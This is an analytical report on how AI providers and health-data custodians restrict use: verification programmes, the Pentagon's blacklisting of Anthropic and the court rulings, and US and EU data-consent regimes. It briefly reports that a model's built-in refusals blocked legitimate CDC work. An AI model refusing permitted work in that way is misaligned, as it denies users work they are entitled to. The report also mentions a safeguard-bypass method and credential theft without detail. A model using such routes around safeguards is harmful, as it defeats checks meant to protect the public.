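In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and hand over finished work, such as a report on the flaws they found. Clients never send the model a request or see its raw output. Anthropic is now also taking applications for certain defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers type their own instructions. A firm that serves clients without approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its access.

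Keeping the model away from the client and holding the firm responsible reaches downstream users better than a licence clause, because the provider doesn't need to bind the client at all. But somebody has to discover an unapproved service, and a member that passes clients' work off as its own would be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

A provider can also build a purpose into the product. Pogorelec notes that large companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme if they use it through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Customers get the strongest model for one job, so Anthropic has less need to ask what they want it for.

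OpenAI has adopted similar methods. According to the software security website AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April under its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme, two weeks after Anthropic launched its own verification programme. Claude blocked a request from AppSec Santa's writer one morning, and the writer received approval from Anthropic that afternoon. That is quick enough for a working professional but leaves little time for a thorough investigation. OpenAI also announced in 2025 that vetted life-science researchers could apply for versions of its models with fewer biology safeguards.

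### How people get past the checks

A person who cannot get access honestly can trick the public version of the model or use somebody else's account. Both have happened.

Within weeks of Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a method for bypassing its safeguards. Both the public and restricted versions became unavailable, so vetted users lost access because of a weakness in safeguards meant for everyone else. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that by 1 July Anthropic had restored both versions, with a new classifier that blocked this method in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known method, and attackers will look for others.

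The second route is vulnerable to stolen accounts, because a thief can use the access granted to the account's owner. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to business customers, and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. This explains several of the programme's requirements. Members must use more than a password to sign in, and at the Defense level they must replace the digital keys their software uses at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Applicants for Red Team Access must also run background checks and keep the work on devices the organisation controls.

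Anthropic has since held back models because it could not police their use well enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, described its voluntary steps to slow down. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers fell short of the standard he thought more capable models required, which delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

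Anthropic's pause came three weeks after it released Fable 5.2 and described that model's safeguards as no weaker than before. The pause is consistent with that claim, because a more capable model does more damage each time a classifier misses something, and a filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. The pause is the best evidence that a provider will give up revenue when it cannot control how people use a model. But it is one company's decision, and the company can reverse it. Delay also provides less protection if others catch up, and Anthropic expects cheap, fast models with powerful hacking abilities to arrive soon.

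### What the checks cost

All of this depends on the provider watching its customers. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in return for Claude without its filters. Their conversations may contain a client's unpublished security weaknesses, which a thief would want. Hospitals and banks have similar worries about their own records, and some buy AI services only if the provider agrees to zero data retention, meaning that it keeps nothing after answering.

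To ease this conflict, Anthropic developed its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic can still run its misuse detection on it. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it has let some customers use its strongest models with no data retention, which makes it less able to review their past requests together for signs of misuse. Individual users have no comparable option if Anthropic asks them for a passport and a face scan.

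Legitimate users also lose out. Even a skilled independent tester cannot apply for Red Team Access, because Anthropic accepts only organisations. A newly founded firm may have to wait until it is a year old or find another kind of proof. Users on the free plan cannot join the programme. Anthropic warned in its approval letter that even members would sometimes find legitimate work blocked, and invited them to report mistakes.

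Excluding defenders from Mythos also affects security. According to Pogorelec, an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos detected were missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Defenders without access will presumably miss some of those flaws, leaving them for others to find. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, however, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%, so a defender who can use Opus without those safeguards gets most of the benefit.

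The remaining drawback is that a private company decides who counts as legitimate. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme with banks' "know your customer" checks, which establish what is normal for a customer and look harder at risky ones. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from blame for future attacks. The comparison fits the method, but the law requires banks to do these checks under rules that regulators write and enforce, while Anthropic writes its own rules. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

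Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and two other outside evaluators access to its models similar to an employee's. They could in principle measure how often the company's classifiers are wrong. But their job is to assess the models, not to hear the appeals that testers need when they lose their accounts.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October 2026, listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. A security team that had done nothing wrong might therefore be refused because of its country's laws. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

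## Who prevails when the customer is a government?

A supplier has less power to enforce use restrictions on a government than on most customers. A government can classify what it does with a model, and it has legal powers over the supplier that a bank or a hospital lacks. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used some of those powers against Anthropic because the company would not drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude.

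### The two uses Anthropic kept forbidden

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 they gained access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts, which the two sides mostly did not dispute, come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

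Anthropic's policy for government customers was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon system finds and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing either ban. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, and the scoring system could not block a request. The company also could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as the developer of an open-weight model, and the two bans depended on the Pentagon and its contractors choosing to obey them.

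In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in all its contracts for AI services.

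### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Judge Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

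Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two separate laws that Claude was a supply-chain risk.

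The damage went well beyond the Pentagon contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

In court, the government described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

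The government also kept dealing with the company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

### Whose judgement decides a lawful use?

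The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two bans ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and it objected to who had written them.

The department had good reasons to object. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and commanders answer to an elected president. A supplier's terms also give a say to a company that nobody elected and that cannot see the classified facts. The scope of the terms is disputed too. A system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any person could react is arguably an autonomous weapon, though few people would want it switched off. An officer who is unsure whether Anthropic would object has to ask the company or do without the model. Michael said that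 Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to request an exception, which he took as a demand for a role in approving operations.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the product will do. The problem also grows with the number of suppliers, since a military that uses dozens of AI products could have to follow dozens of private rulebooks.

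Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its reason for the weapons ban was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, which a product's maker is well placed to know. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise refuse to certify a plane for a certain manoeuvre without claiming command of the air force.

The surveillance ban rested less on technical knowledge. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had not yet considered it. He may well be right, but this political judgement is the part of Anthropic's position most exposed to the Pentagon's objection. Anthropic also had a simpler argument, that a company may decline to sell, which did not depend on either ban being wise. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.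 Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it.

The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using it on unrelated work. Anthropic's argument supports its right to refuse the new term, but not a right to keep the customer. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". So even on the view most favourable to the supplier, a government that dislikes a purpose restriction can avoid it by buying from someone else. The litigation was about what else the government could do to the company.

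### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of the two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
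| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, unlawful | 25 September 2026, upheld 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, in breach of the First Amendment. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government produced no evidence that the company could do this and later backed away from the claim. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Michael had tied to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain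 risk and had been entitled to a hearing before the penalties took effect. She set aside the label and blocked the wider bans on agencies and contractors.

The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the other label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

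Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's final ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, take data from it, add a harmful function or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this describes spies and saboteurs. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority gave the verbs their dictionary meanings. To manipulate is to control skilfully, to deny is to decline to allow, and neither requires bad intent. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

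On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, during which the Pentagon gave it a $200 million contract. The department acted against the company only when it refused the "all lawful uses" term. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion, noting that the two bans had been in force for two years without complaint and that the threats began only after the dispute reached the newspapers. Both sequences are accurate, but the refusal and the publicity came within days of each other, so the timing alone can't show which provoked Hegseth.

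The majority gave two practical reasons to fear that Claude might fail the military. One was that restrictions Anthropic had trained into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The incident the government repeatedly cited to Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The incident is evidence that built-in refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it involved a public-health agency using the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic had not adapted for government.

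The other reason was a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation then under way overseas. In Lin's account, the evidence for this reason was thinner. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a remark to a software vendor, but nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The remark could still have worried a commander who heard of it during a war. But if asking how a customer uses a product can count as evidence that the supplier is a security risk, suppliers will be slow to ask, and Anthropic had few other ways to learn of a breach.

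Katsas's broader concern was "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That concern is about refusals in the model, which a new contract term does not remove. The government conceded as much in San Francisco, where its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it, whatever the contract said. Signing on 27 February would therefore not have ended the concern.

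Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the free-speech question. She concluded that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She added that, under the majority's definition, a contractor would become a supply-chain risk as soon as it was "willing and able to enforce" contractual limits on its product that the department considered unreasonable. On that reading, a supplier that can enforce its restrictions is more likely to be deemed a risk than one that can't. The majority would probably answer that a restriction the supplier can enforce is the kind that can make a weapon system fail.

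Frazier (2026) sides with Henderson in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind deserved more weight than dictionary definitions. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The court had not ruled on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November.

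For now, Anthropic has defeated the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems.

### What OpenAI accepted

Anthropic's refusal was easier to punish because its competitors were willing to supply the government. OpenAI had won an agreement of the same size in June 2025, and Google and Elon Musk's company xAI won theirs in July. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced a classified deal on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order.

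OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions about people. The contract language it published is more permissive than that suggests. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every strike.

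OpenAI and the Pentagon responded to criticism within days by adding that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial brokers. This goes further than the original clause, since such purchases are often legal. Much still depends on "intentionally", because an agency that collects Americans' messages while watching foreigners can say it did not mean to.

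OpenAI argued that its real protection would come from running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety filters on them, and involving staff with security clearances. It also said that the contract tied the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so the limits would hold even if those laws were later relaxed. If the filters work as described, OpenAI can notice and block a forbidden request, while Anthropic had stricter contract terms but no way to check compliance. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the work is classified and OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

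The filters are also the kind of supplier control that worried the D.C. Circuit's majority, because they could stop a model in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon accepted them from a company that had agreed to its terms, which suggests that it objected more to a supplier claiming the right to overrule it on lawful uses than to a supplier having the technical means to do so.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

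Microsoft had cut off a military customer a few months earlier. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

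Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military, and in May it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines. After the *Guardian*'s report it hired a law firm to investigate again. The investigators did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers not to. They worked from the company's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages.

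Those records supported parts of the story, showing how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using Microsoft's AI services. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. He thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

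Microsoft could therefore see how much data was stored and which type of service was used, but not the recordings. The amount alone would not have revealed a breach, since a hospital system might store as much. Journalists reported what the data was for, based on accounts from people inside the operation. Microsoft's employees had also been protesting against its military contracts for months. Without the leak, Microsoft would probably have continued to host the surveillance data for a fee, even though its terms prohibited the surveillance.

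Microsoft could act once it knew because it owned the servers. Anthropic could not have done the same with Claude Gov. But switching off a service does not delete the data a customer has collected. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work.

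Microsoft enforced its terms against a foreign military, which could not blacklist it across the American government. Microsoft was also by far the larger business partner. Anthropic faced its own government, which could threaten its other customers, and it lost business over a restriction that nobody had accused the Pentagon of breaking. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a supplier can hold a government to its terms only if it needs the government less than the government needs it.

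### Suppliers that rewrite their own terms

A supplier can also drop a restriction before any customer forces it to. OpenAI's use policy once banned "military and warfare" as a category. In January 2024, *The Intercept* reported that OpenAI had removed those words. OpenAI kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people, but said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission. By the end of that year, it had partnered with Anduril, an arms maker, on systems that defend against drones.

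In November 2024, Meta kept the ban on military use in its Llama policy but made an exception for US national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and later for close American allies. The exception came days after news that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama. Since then, the policy has worked more like a restriction on who uses the model than on what they use it for, because Meta allows one army to do what it forbids another. Meta can do this because users make the promises in a licence to the licensor, who is free to waive them, and nobody else can enforce them.

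In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and a colleague justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The pledge was not a contract with the employees who had pushed for it, so they had no legal means of keeping it in place.

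Anthropic's terms moved in the same direction for most of its dealings with the Pentagon. It wrote a more permissive policy for national security customers, then agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It kept its bans on two uses, which it described as tied to its founding purpose. Those bans have lasted because its leaders were willing to lose a $200 million agreement over them. A later chief executive, or the same one under heavier pressure, could drop them without breaking a legally enforceable promise.

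## How do health data and research ethics limit secondary use?

The limits on a medical research dataset usually start with the people it describes. Volunteers consent to certain uses, and hospitals, universities and funders pass those limits on to later researchers. Llama's ban on military use, by contrast, was a promise users made only to Meta, so Meta could exempt American defence agencies from it.

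An invented case shows how these limits work in the United States. Ruth joins a heart disease study at a university hospital. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, pays for the study. Lund, who runs it, takes a sample of Ruth's blood and sequences her genome. Two years later Marsh, a researcher at another university, wants to use the data to study diabetes.

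### What the volunteer agrees to

Lund needs Ruth's informed consent, which means that Ruth agrees to take part after learning what the study involves. The Common Rule, a set of federal rules on research with people, requires this consent. It covers research that any of 17 federal departments and agencies conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (Majumder, 2018, *United States*). An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, checks the study plan and the consent form before Lund recruits anyone.

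According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the consent form must also include one of two statements about secondary use. One is that researchers may remove identifying details from Ruth's samples and use them in future studies without asking her again. The other is that nobody will use her samples or information in future research. Lund chooses the statement, and Ruth can accept it or stay out of the study. Where relevant, Lund must also tell her that somebody may profit from the research and that it includes whole genome sequencing.

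If Lund wants to share data that still identify Ruth, the current rules let Lund ask at the outset for her broad consent, which covers storage of her data and later research described only in general terms. She would not hear about Marsh's diabetes study, but the consent form must describe the types of institutions or researchers that might use her data. The University of North Carolina's guide *Final (Revised) Common Rule* lists new exemptions for storage and secondary research under broad consent. A review board does a shorter review, which for Marsh's study includes checking that the research falls within what Ruth agreed to.

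Broad consent is used because nobody can list every future use of health data in advance, and developers have the same problem with their models. A consent form that covers more uses restricts each of them less.

### The exemption for de-identified data

The Common Rule covers secondary research on data only if the information is "identifiable", meaning the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. If Lund removes Ruth's name and other direct identifiers and sends Marsh the rest, Marsh's study normally falls outside the rule, whatever its subject. The Common Rule then requires neither Ruth's consent nor a review board's approval.

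The hospital's own records come under a separate federal law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 types of identifier, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. To share records that still count as identifiable, the hospital needs the patient's authorisation, a review board's approval, or a data use agreement covering a "limited data set" without certain direct identifiers.

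HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and some of the firms that work for them, but not everyone who holds health information. Majumder notes that it may not cover a company that makes fitness trackers, so the law may protect heart readings held by a clinic but not the same readings held by that company.

The exemption makes sense if the main danger of secondary research is that it exposes people. But Ruth might object to anybody using her genome to study ancestry, even if nobody could tell it was hers.

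Genomes are also difficult to anonymize. The revised Common Rule doesn't treat genetic sequences as inherently identifiable, but it requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. The agencies named whole genome sequencing as the first technology to review. Majumder describes a wider shift towards requiring consent before researchers share genomic data, with broad consent accepted. NIH expects participants' consent to such sharing in the studies it funds. A funder can therefore use its grants to impose a limit that the Common Rule doesn't.

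### Turning consent into a code

Marsh will probably never see Ruth's consent form, so somebody has to convert its terms into a label that travels with the data. Dyke, Philippakis and colleagues (2016), in *Consent Codes*, proposed 19 standard labels for genomic datasets, reusing abbreviations from NIH's own list where they could. Each dataset gets one main category and can also carry further limits and requirements. These are some of the codes:

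| Code | Limit | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| HMB | Health, medical or biomedical purposes, excluding the study of ancestry | The subject of the new study |
| DS-[disease] | Purposes related to a named disease | The subject of the new study |
| NPU | Not-for-profit organisations only | The applicant's employer |
| GS-[region] | Use within a named region | The applicant's location |
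| IRB | Local ethics approval required | A document from the applicant's review board |
| TS-[months] | Use for a fixed period | The date |

If Ruth agreed to any health research by non-commercial bodies, her data carry the codes HMB and NPU, and Marsh's diabetes study qualifies. If Ruth agreed only to research on heart disease, Marsh would have to show that the diabetes study was related to heart disease.

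Before Lund submits the data, Lund's university certifies to NIH which limits the consent forms impose. Volunteers in one study may have agreed to different uses of their data, so AnVIL, an NIH platform for genomic research, puts each consent group in a separate workspace. Because the codes are standardised, software can search for datasets that allow a given use, and Dyke and colleagues hoped software could eventually check compliance automatically.

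A volunteer's choice can change meaning when it is translated into a code. A volunteer who chooses "not-for-profit use only" may not want anyone to make money from her genome, but the code restricts which organisations can use the data. Its definition doesn't stop a university from using the data and later selling a licence for what it discovers. Restricting organisations makes the limit easier to apply, since anyone can check whether an applicant is a charity, but much less precise as a rule about purpose.

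Other wishes may have no code. In 2018 Majumder noted that NIH's standard list had no "domestic use only" label, although her survey suggested that sharing data with researchers abroad made about a quarter of Americans more concerned about privacy and security. Dyke and colleagues did include a geographical code. Data holders also have reasons to prefer fewer limits. The Kids First Data Resource Center, which holds genomic data on childhood diseases, prioritizes projects that allow broad sharing over those with consent for only one disease.

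The most general uses were the hardest to classify. Researchers often want genomic data to develop statistical methods or software, which was the purpose of 26% of 945 applications to one NIH-backed collection. A method developed on heart patients' data may later be useful for almost any disease, which volunteers may not have considered when they agreed to heart research. Dyke and colleagues judged that this work poses less risk to volunteers, because researchers aren't trying to learn about individuals, and allowed it unless a dataset carries a code forbidding it.

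### Who decides and who signs

Marsh applies to a data access committee, which reviews requests for restricted data. *Controlled Access under Review* (Shabani, Dyke and colleagues, 2015) describes the committee's main tasks as checking that the proposed use fits the original consent and that the applicant is qualified.

Committees differ in their independence. The ones that control dbGaP, the NIH's database of genetic studies, consist of federal employees and do not include the researchers who collected the data. Many others, including those for studies in the European Genome-phenome Archive, are run by the study teams. A member of Lund's team would know what worried the volunteers, but might also want to keep the data from a rival. Shabani and colleagues suggest adding an independent steering committee to monitor decisions and hear appeals. Anthropic's verification programme for security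 professionals is closer to a committee run by the study team, since the company that made the model also judges the applicants.

Data access committees do not usually repeat the ethics review. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing*, report that committees often see ethics review as the data user's responsibility and sometimes ask for proof of approval from the user's own institution.

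If the committee approves, Marsh accepts a data use agreement, a contract that limits how she uses, stores and shares the data. dbGaP users agree to keep to the approved use, report security incidents, destroy their local copies when the project ends, and not share their logins or try to identify anyone. The user's institution often co-signs an access agreement, so Marsh's university has its own reason to train and supervise her. By contrast, a programmer can accept most open-weight model licences with a click, without the employer's lawyers knowing.

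Several people and organisations share responsibility for keeping the new study within Ruth's consent:

| Step | Who is answerable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the data | Lund, under the review board's oversight | Obtaining valid consent |
| Depositing the data | Lund's university | Telling NIH accurately what the consent allows |
| Approving the new study | The data access committee | Matching the study to the codes and checking the applicant |
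| Using the data | Marsh and her university | Keeping to the agreement |
| Setting the conditions | NIH, as funder | Requiring grant holders to share data, running the database and withdrawing access |

The penalties mostly concern things that researchers need for their work. A database can suspend or end Marsh's access and notify her university.

Federal funding also helps protect study data from outsiders. Majumder explains that federally funded researchers automatically receive a certificate of confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose identifiable, sensitive information from the study, with a few exceptions, such as when the volunteer consents. NIH originally offered these certificates so that researchers could refuse to identify volunteers in legal proceedings. A hospital therefore has a legal basis for resisting this kind of demand, whereas Anthropic had to rely on its own contract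 terms in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Bringing the researcher to the data

For years, approved researchers downloaded a copy of the data and analysed it on a local computer. Dahlquist, Nelson and Fullerton (2023), in *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, compared this arrangement with five newer NIH platforms, using 94 public documents collected in 2021. On these platforms, the data stay on central servers, where researchers log in to analyse them. Such a controlled system is called a secure research environment.

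The change is similar to the difference between an open-weight model and a hosted one. Once Marsh has a copy, NIH has to rely on her to store it safely and delete it, and on somebody to report any problem. Inside a secure environment, the operator can control several things directly:

- **Exports.** BioData Catalyst, the platform for heart, lung and blood research, does not let users download restricted data on individual participants. Marsh can take out a chart or an average, but not Ruth's record.
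- **Logs.** AnVIL and BioData Catalyst record all activity and review it regularly.
- **Withdrawal.** Closing Marsh's account ends her access to the data at once, whether or not she cooperates.

Logs record what Marsh does but not why. However, the operator also knows which project the committee approved and can compare the logs with it. Repeated searches for psychiatric diagnoses would stand out in a diabetes study, whereas the same searches by an anonymous customer would not.

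Better monitoring can also replace some advance checks. The All of Us Research Program, a large NIH study of Americans' health, approves researchers instead of having a committee review each project in advance. As Dahlquist and colleagues describe it, a researcher proves their identity, completes training and accepts a code of conduct, and their institution signs an agreement. A board checks compliance with the code, and anyone can ask it to review a study. A researcher who breaks the rules may lose their account and face financial or legal consequences, and the programme may publish their name and affiliation.

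### The European Health Data Space

The American system relies heavily on consent forms, and on funders' conditions where the law leaves gaps, while the European Union has written the permitted purposes into law. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, requires hospitals and most other holders of health data to make the data available for approved secondary uses. Each EU country must set up at least one health data access body to decide who may use the data.

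An access body may approve a project only if it needs the data for one of these purposes:

- protecting public or occupational health
- making policy or carrying out regulatory work in health or care
- producing official statistics on health or care
- teaching in health or care at vocational or university level
- scientific research on health or care, including developing products and training AI systems
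- improving the care that patients receive

Only public bodies, or others working on their behalf, can use the data for public health, policy or statistics.

The regulation also prohibits using data obtained this way to make decisions that harm the people concerned, such as refusing them a job, raising their insurance premiums or denying them a loan. It bans using the data for advertising or marketing, for developing harmful products such as weapons, tobacco and illicit drugs, and for activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law. These prohibitions resemble those in a model's use policy, but they apply on top of a short list of allowed purposes, so a use that appears on neither list is also forbidden.

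This scheme does not require Europeans' consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason and can change their minds later. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, and countries may in some cases let public-health bodies use data from people who have opted out.

A company or university that wants the data applies for a permit. It must name everyone who would have access, explain the intended use in detail, show relevant expertise and describe its safeguards. The access body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. The permit sets out the purpose, the people and the period, which can be up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The body must publish its decision within 30 working days, including the reasons for any refusal. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, so outsiders can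 compare what an applicant promised with what it did.

All access under a permit takes place in a secure environment. The operator must keep access logs for at least a year and check every download, because users may take out only non-personal data. Users get pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces the person's identity, only if anonymous data would not serve the purpose. Some applicants submit a question and receive only a statistical answer, without access to the records.

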